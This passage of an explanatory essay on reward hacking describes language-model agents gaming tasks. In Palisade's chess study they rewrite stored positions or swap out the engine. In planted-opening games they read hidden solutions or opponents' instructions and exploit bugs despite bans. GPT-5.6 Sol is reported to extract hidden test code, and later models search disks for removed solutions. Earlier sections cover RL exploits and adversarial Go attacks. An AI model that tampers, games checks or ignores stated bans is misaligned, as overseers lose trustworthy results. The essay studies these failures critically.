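An agent rewarded only for reaching the Oracle never discovered this. The language model's preferences probably helped, because they encouraged the agent to fight and stay alive, and the most preferred messages included offers to eat the corpses of monsters. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected that their method explored more deeply than earlier ones and so reached rarer parts of the game. One of the researchers' experiments gives this some support, since the agent succeeded much more consistently with the preferences of the largest version of Llama 2 than with those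 of two smaller versions.

However, another experiment suggests that stronger exploration is only part of the explanation. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle, even though the fault was still there.

The language model's reward also looked sensible on its own. A NetHack character starts with a pet, and agents trained on the game's own reward killed it 99% of the time, partly because this earns points. Agents trained only on the language model's preferences killed it 33% of the time and scored higher. The hallucination trick appeared when the researchers combined these preferences with the reward for finding the Oracle. They call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but unwanted behaviour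 together.

### Why the score cannot reveal a fault

The NetHack agent's success rate rose because the agent was getting better at earning its reward, which is also why AlphaGo Zero's results improved. On a chart, the increase would have looked like a breakthrough.

A sudden jump in performance can come from an exploit or from better play. The best Q*bert agent trained with a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775 points, so a score of a million looks suspicious. But AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol was also a startling jump, and it came from better Go. Unreliable results don't clearly indicate an exploit either. The Q*bert bug worked in only 8 of 30 test games, but the agent that had learned to open a hole in Breakout's wall was also erratic, and often lost quickly with only a few points.

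Watching the play is much more informative if the viewer knows the game. Anyone can see that an agent has not left the first level, but recognising why a monster suddenly looks like the Oracle requires some knowledge of NetHack. The Q*bert researchers could see their bug but could not explain it. Strange play can also be good play, such as Move 37, which some people mistook for an error.

An agent can learn to mislead people if their judgments determine its reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched short clips of a robot hand and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

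### Repairing the program or the score

To decide what to repair, designers can imagine a perfect score, one that rises only when the agent achieves the real aim. If the unwanted behaviour would still earn points, they need to change the program. The StarCraft agents that handed over their soldiers could win battles that way, so counting wins more accurately would not have stopped them. If the behaviour would earn nothing under a perfect score, designers need to change the score they are using. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in Pokémon Red that earned a reward for every new screen it saw, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in its first town and watched the water and flowers, because their animations kept producing slightly different screens. Its developer raised the amount of change that counted as new, and the agent began exploring the rest of the map.

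The designers of the Minecraft and NetHack rewards chose reasonable goals but used poor evidence that the agent had achieved them. In Minecraft, designers could count crafting events instead of items in the inventory, or they could fix the inventory. For NetHack, Klissarov and his co-authors made a version of the task called "oracle-sober", which the agent could complete only when it was not hallucinating. The agent still succeeded, though less often. This version is slightly too strict because it would also reject an agent that reached the real Oracle while hallucinating. Checking the character's true identity would avoid that.

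Penalties are a riskier repair because an agent may still score higher by breaking the rule and taking the penalty. The hide-and-seek researchers deducted 10 points from agents that strayed too far outside the playground. A game lasted 240 steps, and the first 96 were preparation time with no reward, so a hider that stayed out of sight for the rest earned 144 points. With a single deduction, a hider that left the playground to stay out of sight could still have finished with 134 points. With a deduction at every step, it would have lost more than it could earn by hiding. A wall that nobody can pass avoids this problem because agents can't leave.

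Researchers sometimes leave a known fault in place. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) kept the original Oracle task "for completeness" because it was still difficult, but acknowledged that earlier agents had solved it by reward hacking. Keeping the task makes comparison with older results easier, but the success rate alone cannot show whether an agent met the Oracle or ate a mold.

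Repairing one fault often exposes another because a learner tends to settle on the most rewarding behaviour it has found. Suppose one exploit earns 100 points, a second earns 90 and proper play earns 60. An agent that has found the first gains nothing by switching to the second, so the designers may see the second only after they have fixed the first. A repair can also make a new exploit possible. The hiders could push ramps through the edge of the playground only after the researchers built walls there.

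Dharna and colleagues present the StarCraft escape as another example of a repair leading to more trouble. In their account, it happened after the researchers had stopped agents from farming shields. Foerster's own account places the escape in the first experiments, so the order is uncertain. Repairs also don't always lead to more trouble. The Pokémon agent went exploring after one adjustment, and the sober NetHack agent found the real Oracle.

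### Can the method of discovery separate strategies from exploits?

These cases are strong evidence against using the search process to distinguish strategies from exploits. The evolution strategy did not look ahead, yet it found both good play in Breakout and a bug in Q*bert. Looking ahead would not have kept it from finding the bug. AlphaGo's tree search relies on a program to work out the position after each move. If a similar search played chess with the invented club's faulty code, the phantom rook would appear in its tree as a free rook, and the search would favour castling for the same reason that it favours any other strong move.

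Exploits can take as much skill as strategies, so skill doesn't distinguish the two. The NetHack agent had to survive for thousands of turns, kill the right monster, eat it, and then hold back while something attacked. That plan is longer and more delicate than many legitimate ways to win a game.

The other ways of telling a strategy from an exploit still work, though these cases test them. People who judge a win by what the program allows have to say which program they mean. NetHack's own code treated the creature beside the agent as an ordinary monster, and only the researchers' added code counted it as the Oracle. Judging by what players accept gives a clearer answer. NetHack players don't object to eating a yellow mold, but they would not agree that doing so counts as finding the Oracle.

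Judged by the task's purpose, the hallucination is also a fault, because the researchers wanted an agent that could travel deep into the dungeon. Box surfing is harder to judge this way, because Baker and colleagues wanted inventive tactics in a realistic environment, and surfing was inventive but physically unrealistic. They count it among the six stages of strategy that their agents developed, but they also list it with the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

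## Whether a discovery works beyond one opponent or one program

The phantom rook wins only on the invented club's server, and the knight trick only against one rival program. Move 37 seems to have wider value, since KataGo, a different Go program, later recommended nearly the same play. A stricter standard could therefore require a strategy to succeed against other opponents and in other versions of the game, as well as use legal moves.

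### Paper against rock

Suppose someone playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper gains an average of

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25

per round. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 a round. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this particular player.

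In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing paper wins on average against a player who favours rock, but loses every round to a player who always chooses scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time, which gives an average score of zero against every opponent, including the one who favours rock.

Exploitability measures how much a best response could gain. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for *n* players as

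e(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)].

Here π lists every player's strategy, and uᵢ is player *i*'s average payoff. The maximum is what player *i* could earn by switching to a best response, π′ᵢ, while the others keep their strategies, π₋ᵢ. If both players favour rock as above, each averages 0 and could earn 0.25 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both always play paper, it is 1. It is zero only at an equilibrium. According to the same paper, tests against fixed opponents can reward "brittle agents", which exploit those opponents' flaws but have serious flaws of their own.

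A player can also compromise by following the equilibrium strategy 80% of the time and playing paper otherwise. This earns 0.05 a round from the player who favours rock, but risks losing 0.2 a round to someone who always plays scissors. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that looks for an opponent's flaws in the record of earlier hands. In two small versions of poker, the program made significant gains against flawed, hand-written opponents and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies.

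A discovery that works only against particular opponents should still count as strategy. If a strategy had to work against everyone, only equilibrium play would qualify. Chess players study their next opponent's games and choose openings accordingly, and Diplodocus's German fleets succeeded partly because people playing France misjudged them.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass, like any other player.

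The attacker was trained much like AlphaZero, with two main changes. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.

The attacker started with random settings and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and eventually they let KataGo search further ahead.

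The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting points. The researchers used a computer scoring rule that skips this step. The attacker left stones scattered in territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker then passed too, and KataGo got no points for the territory with enemy stones in it.

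Most human players would say that KataGo had won those games. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under this scoring rule and that they had configured it to use the rule. They then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, learned to capture a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. Until late in the attack, KataGo could save the ring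 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find.

Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 simulations per move, but the attacker won 97% of games against 4,096 simulations, 82% against a million and 72% against ten million, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions where it could still have saved itself, and it chose a losing move every time.

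David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that its network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and, in a ring, counts the same liberties repeatedly. This would make the ring look very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the real position was almost the same.

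Self-play training can leave such a flaw in place, although some idealised forms of it approach an equilibrium in theory. Rings are rare in normal games, and if neither copy of the program tries to build and capture one, training does not correct the program's misjudgment of them.

### Beginners, experts and other programs

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it comfortably with both colours. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The researchers were looking for a circular relationship like this, as in rock-paper-scissors. They say they would have hesitated to call the result an attack if they had just trained a stronger Go player.

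People can use the ring too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the method as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

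The trick also works against other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other players have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

### Three attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with rings to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original attacker could beat KataGo only when KataGo barely searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. The retrained attacker won 56% of games against the old KataGo, down from 97% for the original attacker.

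Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo after more of this training and tried two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

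| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer program | – | 78% at 65,536 |

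All the attackers in the table used rings, of different shapes. Another attacker found a new way to trick the December 2023 version of KataGo into giving away two stones. KataGo could normally have captured one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, and did worse when KataGo searched more.

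With the defences, each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, and finding new attackers often took more computing power. But the nine rounds also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it started from.

People can handle all the rings easily. The defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time. The programs learned to handle particular rings but not this general method. The vision transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

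### Is the ring a strategy?

Every move in these games was legal, and the software that ran them worked correctly, so people who judge a win by what the software allows have no objection to the ring. People who judge by what players accept will mostly agree, because Go players expect their opponents to look for weaknesses. Sirlin would presumably expect the losing side to learn the defence. The two groups are more likely to disagree about the passing trick, since it depends on a scoring rule that people don't use when they play at a board.

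People who judge by purpose have to ask what the attacker was for. Wang and colleagues wanted to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it did this very well. Anyone hoping to train a strong Go player would have been as disappointed as the CoastRunners researchers, because its score, the number of wins against KataGo, rose nearly to the maximum while it remained a beginner at Go.

The ring is therefore a good strategy against KataGo but a poor one for Go in general. The attacker's wins count because its moves are legal, but they do not show that it discovered a better way to play Go. Move 37 supports that kind of claim because its value does not seem to depend on an opponent's blunder.

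However, "one particular player" doesn't quite describe the victim, because so many of the strongest programs share the weakness. In a tournament open only to those programs, building rings might be the best plan. The ring still exploits a weakness in the opponent, because a sound player would not fall for it, and even amateurs can avoid it.

### Fireballs that never formed

The ring works on any server that follows the rules of Go, provided the opponent has the flaw. A trick can also depend on one version of the game. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a scene from the shooting game Doom without letting it practise in Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, gives the reward as the number of time steps the agent survives, up to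 2,100. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 over 100 games.

The agent practised in a learned copy of the game. One neural network compressed each screen image into a short list of numbers, and a second learned to predict the next list. A small controller then learned to choose movements by training on these predictions.

In this copy of Doom, the agent found a way of moving that kept fireballs from forming. The same movements failed in the actual game, where the monsters kept shooting.

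Doom's code creates a fireball and moves it across the room. The learned copy only predicts what is likely to appear next, so some unusual movements presumably led it to predict a room without fireballs. This makes the trick a program exploit, even though no programmer wrote the faulty part. The researchers built the copy to prepare an agent for Doom, which weakens any argument that the copy was itself the game and that the agent played it brilliantly.

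According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a controller that Ha and Schmidhuber trained entirely inside an imperfect, learned copy of Doom worked in the real game without further training. The copy has a setting that controls how uncertain its predictions are. More randomness should make it harder for an exact series of movements to suppress every fireball, but too much would make the copy a poor guide to the real game.

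### Checking whether a win carries over

Researchers can repeat a winning line of play in a program that someone else wrote from the rules. This would expose the phantom rook, because a correct chess program doesn't allow castling with a missing rook. It would not expose the ring, which is legal in any correct program, or the queen farmer, which would collect the same points on any server that rewarded captures.

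A strategy that works in two programs may also be exploiting a bug they share. An emulator is software that imitates an old console and runs the original game's code, so a bug in that code will appear in every accurate emulator. Repeating the Q*bert result in a second emulator could show that the first emulator didn't cause it, but not that the million points came from good play. Failure in a second program can also be misleading, because an agent that relies on exact timing may fail after a delay that no human player would notice.

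Changing the opponent helps identify tricks like the ring, but the choice of opponent matters. A researcher who tried the attacker only against other strong Go programs might have concluded from its few wins that the trick barely worked elsewhere. Pelrine's games showed that the trick transferred to other programs much better than the attacker did, because he could adapt it to each one. If every program in the test had the same flaw, a high win rate against all of them would not show that the play was sound, and a single game against a human novice was more informative.

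A more demanding check is to find a best response. A computer can calculate one exactly in small games, but researchers have to train an approximate one in large games, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their method learned to beat a copy of AlphaZero at Go. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move.

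Repeating this check during training can show whether a system is becoming harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hidden hands. In a small three-player game, opponents trained to beat an early version earned about 1 unit a round, but only about 0.25 against later versions.

A trained attacker's win rate shows the least a player can be exploited, since a better attacker might win more often. Against a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defence, one new attacker won 4% of games at 4,096 simulations, while another won 59%. Researchers who had trained only the first might have concluded that the program was nearly safe. A successful attack also reveals a flaw in the player as a whole, without showing which of its ideas are bad. KataGo's mistakes with rings, for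 example, are no reason to reject the corner openings it suggests.

Researchers can also tell the opponent about the trick and see whether it still works. Libratus kept winning after professionals had seen the hands it held, strong evidence that its play did not rely on surprise. The ring fails against an amateur who knows about it but often succeeds against versions of KataGo that have trained on thousands of rings, so this test is useful only if the opponent can act on the warning. Even a trick that fails after a warning may have been the right choice for one game, as when a chess player saves an unsound opening for an opponent who has never seen it.

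## Language models that can reach the files behind the game

The attacker that beat KataGo could only place a stone or pass, and its training gave it no way to learn that some wins would not count. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle had a reward but no description of the task. Language models, by contrast, learn from large amounts of text and can usually state the rules of chess. They take instructions in ordinary words, and developers often let them run commands on a computer. A language model playing chess may therefore be able to change the file that holds the position, and the person who sets the task can tell it not to. If that person doesn't and the model changes the file, people disagree about whether it cheated or just found an efficient way to follow its instructions.

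### An unwinnable game of chess

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, describes an experiment at Palisade Research, a research group in Berkeley. The researchers asked language models to beat Stockfish, a free chess engine that has topped Chess.com's list of engines several times since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). They told each model to look around, start a game, play Black and win against "a powerful chess engine" by submitting moves through a small program. They did not mention the files behind the game or explain what to do if winning was impossible.

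Each model worked as an agent, with software running the commands it wrote and showing it the results. Throughout the game, the agent repeatedly recorded what the last command revealed, revised its plan, chose the next step and wrote a command. Some commands entered a chess move, while others could list, read or change files. The file holding the current position was close to where the agent started.

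Some agents played chess normally. Others noted that Stockfish was too strong for them and looked for another way to win. Some rewrote the stored position to put Black far ahead. The engine then resigned, as it did whenever its evaluation put it more than five pawns behind. Some agents replaced Stockfish with a weaker engine. Others, without altering the game, started a second copy of Stockfish and played the moves it recommended.

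Rewriting the position and replacing the opponent are clear cases of tampering. Consulting a second engine is harder to classify, because the agent enters only legal moves and leaves the game's files unchanged. Organisers of a human tournament would disqualify a player for this, but it is less clear that a program should be barred from consulting another program. Bondarenko and colleagues still count it as hacking. They mention no wins by this method, which is unsurprising since the second engine was exactly as strong as the opponent.

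### Which models tampered

Palisade's first results, published in February 2025, covered seven models, according to TIME. Two of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, tampered without any hint from the researchers. Both were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer. According to a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and R1 in 11%. Two ordinary language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play could not beat the engine and that bad moves would not confuse it.

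In the later version of the study, o1-preview's rate was 36% in 123 games. With that many games, luck alone could move the figure anywhere between about 28% and 45%, so the two versions are consistent. The newer model o3 tampered or used a second engine in 88% of its games without being given a hint, and it never won a game fairly.

Other models did not fit the pattern these results first suggested, that reasoning models hack and ordinary ones don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked even with its reasoning mode switched off, while the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini never tried to. Bondarenko and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had added safeguards to those two. However, both also failed unusually often to operate the game at all, which may partly explain why they didn't hack.

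The rates also depended on seemingly minor details, including when the games were played. When the researchers stopped calling the engine "powerful", o3 hacked less often, though it did not stop. When they removed the invitation to look around, it started its own copy of Stockfish twice as often. In dozens of games before 23 December 2024, o1-preview hacked consistently, but from the end of that month its behaviour was more varied. The researchers had not kept records of the earlier games, so nobody can check what changed, but they note that companies update their models in the background.

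The researchers used language models to judge what each agent had done, but the judges disagreed about as many as a quarter of the games, so the researchers checked every game played by a reasoning model themselves. Checking by hand is possible for a few hundred games of chess but not for a large set of tests.

### Twenty-one games with planted openings

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used 21 games from TextArena, a collection of text games for language models, and gave the player a mock file system that responds to a handful of commands. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat in known places, so their software could automatically record when a player used one, without the need for judges.

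In the single-player games, a file might contain the solution, or the game might have a bug that the player could find by reading the code. In Wordle, for example, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the program filled out shorter guesses with letters from the secret word, revealing those letters. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the program let the player put a large disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. In the two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's private instructions, and another let the player add text to what the opponent saw on each turn.

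Twelve models each played five series of every game, with three matches per series, and remembered the earlier matches in a series. A series counted as hacked if the model exploited an opening in any of its matches.

| Planted opening | Average share of series hacked | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
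| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Editing what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Average of the four | 17.2% | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

The overall figure of 17.2% is the share of series that were hacked, not of games. If every hacked series contained one hacked game, the share of games would be about 6%. The average for editing is also misleading, because Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of it. The other eleven models average about 1.3%.

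A model's behaviour with one opening is a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs less than any other model but was by far the most likely to interfere with its opponent. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but used a bug in 28% of its series. Using a bug is a program exploit, like castling with the phantom rook, while the other three openings involve tampering. A single rate for "hacking" therefore combines behaviours that people might judge differently.

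The high figure for bugs probably includes some accidents. A weak player of the Tower of Hanoi might put a large disk on a small one by mistake, and the faulty program would accept the move and record a hack. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a player may open a file out of curiosity. Each model played at most 25 series with a bug, so the difference between one model's 28% and another's 40% could easily be luck. But GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series and five models never did, which is much too large a gap to be luck.

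### Hard games and repeated hacks

Five of the models also played three single-player games at different levels of difficulty. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by raising the number of disks from three to seven. Most models hacked more often as the games became harder. A Wordle player with two guesses has little chance of winning honestly, as does a language model playing Stockfish.

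The Q*bert learner kept whatever scored well, so it would not have favored finishing levels if hopping about scored better. The language models, by contrast, often ignored an easy win while honest play was going well. In one pair of examples, the same model played Wordle with six guesses and with two. With only two, it read the program's code, noticed the bug and looked for a file with the answer.

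The models also hacked less when the solution file was harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to find it themselves. The other three models hacked less as the researchers buried the file deeper or encrypted it.

In another experiment, three models played series of ten Wordle games. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but after opening it once, they almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign that it was deliberate. The repetition is good evidence against accident, since a player who opens the same file in game after game is presumably using its contents. But remembering where the file is would explain the repetition without a craving. A player who believed that using the file was allowed would also open it every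 time.

### Does an instruction to win permit anything?

A possible defense of the models is that nobody told them to play fairly. One chess agent wrote that there were "no explicit restrictions against modifying files". In another example, from Schneier's blog, o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

The experiments give this defence some support. Palisade's researchers had told the agents to look around, given them far more access than chess requires, and set a task that they could not complete honestly. A person given the same instructions might suspect that the real test was of computer security. In TextArena, the instructions listed the file commands and noted that they would not use up a turn. Players in the two-player games also learned that the files included notes and summaries of past matches, so they had a good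 reason to browse. A player could come across the opponent's instructions while browsing but would have to add to them deliberately, which may be why most models almost never did.

However, the researchers did explain in the chess instructions that the way to win was to submit moves. They also said that the game was chess, which implied a ban on rewriting the board even though they didn't state it separately. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to get milk doesn't have to add that the friend shouldn't steal it. On Suits's account of games, too, a player who reaches a winning position by rearranging the pieces has not won at chess.

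The defence is stronger for agents that consulted a second engine, because the rules about how the pieces move do not cover outside help, and organisers of human tournaments have to forbid it separately. The defence also has some force in Wordle when the instructions give the location of the answer, because a player could reasonably take that as permission to look.

Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of the other cases well, because what the models wrote shows they could tell legal play from illegal play. While solving the Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote "I can cheat by making direct moves" and called those moves illegal. The model with two guesses at Wordle called the bug a "cheat mechanism" and planned to use it. Palisade's researchers also described their chess task to several chat assistants and asked what an agent would do, and the assistants predicted most of the tricks. One of them,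 o1, suggested that an agent might alter the results, though o1 never tampered in the experiment.

These words are weaker evidence that the models thought the rules applied. People use "cheat" for the secret codes that game developers supply on purpose, and a model might use it that way too. Roth and colleagues also chose which examples to print, and what a model writes before acting may not fully explain why it acts. One example is especially hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-word bug as "off the table because it violates the game's rules", then began investigating where the program stored the secret word. It may have thought the rules covered guesses but not files.

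### When the instructions forbid it

An explicit ban is a better test, because a player who misunderstood the task should stop once somebody explains it. Roth and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules of the game, the second added that the player must follow them, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less as the wording became stricter, but hacking did not disappear. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less under this pressure.

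Even the strictest of these instructions could be misunderstood, since it did not say that opening a particular file would be a hack. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used instructions that named the exact trick being forbidden. Most of its eight tests involved everyday tasks instead of games. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a programmer had to pass a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer.

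Forbidding the trick by name reduced its use by every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seldom used it. In the sales task, the rate fell almost to zero, so these models could follow the rule once they had read it. The ban made much less difference in the programming tasks. Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain much of the hacking in some tasks but little in others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed, but they point out that in most of the tasks at least one model rarely used the trick, so the instructions can't have been too unclear to follow.

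They also tried giving the models a way to admit they could not solve a task. In a data-entry task, one file that should have contained an assignment was empty, and many models invented an answer for it. When the instructions told them to skip anything they could not solve, Grok 4 invented an answer 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. The same approach worked less well in the programming tasks. The instructions for Palisade's chess agents did not include such an option. Some of the agents might not have tampered with the board if they could have satisfied the request by reporting that Stockfish was too strong.

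An agent that types a winning position into a file has not won at chess, even if it thought it was doing what the researchers wanted. But what developers should do next depends largely on whether the agent knew what was allowed. Clearer instructions will help a model that has misread its task, but if a model has read the ban and still looks for the answer, developers need to change its training or put the files out of its reach.

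### What training teaches about bans

Some of this behaviour appears to come from reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after this kind of training for reasoning. All four used the tricks more often after training, by between 32% and 170%. The increase was much larger in programming tasks than in others, and many of the problems developers use for such training are programming problems.

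One explanation is that the models met similar loopholes during training and earned rewards for using them. Another is that reasoning training teaches a general style of problem solving that makes loopholes easier to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because companies do not release the training records of their leading models. They also found that the trained models were better at operating complicated tasks; a model has to be able to navigate a file system to tamper with it.

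When a model is rewarded for exploiting a loophole during training, its instructions can affect what else it learns. In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned the tricks, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, strictly forbidding the tricks made this worse. Models that were told the tricks were acceptable still learned them, but they deceived and sabotaged less.

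A model rewarded for a forbidden trick is also rewarded for ignoring an instruction, and may go on to ignore instructions elsewhere. If the instructions permit the trick, the model can learn it without learning to disobey. In the invented chess club example, a trainer who forbade the phantom rook but kept awarding points for it would teach the system that the club's bans don't matter. The trainer would do better to fix the castling code or stop awarding the points.

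### One model, three measurements

People who evaluate AI systems have to settle the question of cheating because they must record each result as a success or a failure. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks.

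METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

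| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is shorter than 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its time horizon is longer. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes out of six, or 50%, which puts the time horizon at 30 hours.

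Leaving out the doubtful attempts can overstate the model's ability. Language models seem to cheat more on tasks they find hard, so the missing attempts are likely to be ones the model would often have failed. In METR's test, this method also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual method, and it is the most sensible of the three for someone who wants to know what work the model can do. It may still underestimate GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a clearer ban could raise the estimate even if the model's ability stayed the same. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model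 was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI.

The choice of what to count as a win also affects the chess experiment. A table that counted every resignation by the engine would list o3 as having beaten Stockfish, although o3 never won by playing chess.

### Later models

Models from later in 2026 differ widely. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine of them 20 programming problems from large public projects. The real solutions were public, but Gui had removed them from the models' copies of the projects and blocked internet access, so searching for them was useless. Eight of the models searched anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked for later versions of the project, tried to recover deleted records and searched the rest of the disk. No model searched for solutions to two of the easier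 problems, one of which was to correct an email address.

The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, hardly searched. Gui recorded one doubtful action, when it inspected the installed software. He decided that this was ordinary work because the problem concerned software that would not build. Other searches are also hard to classify, since programmers often have good reasons to look around a computer. Gui's count therefore depends partly on how he distinguished exploring the computer from hunting for the answer.

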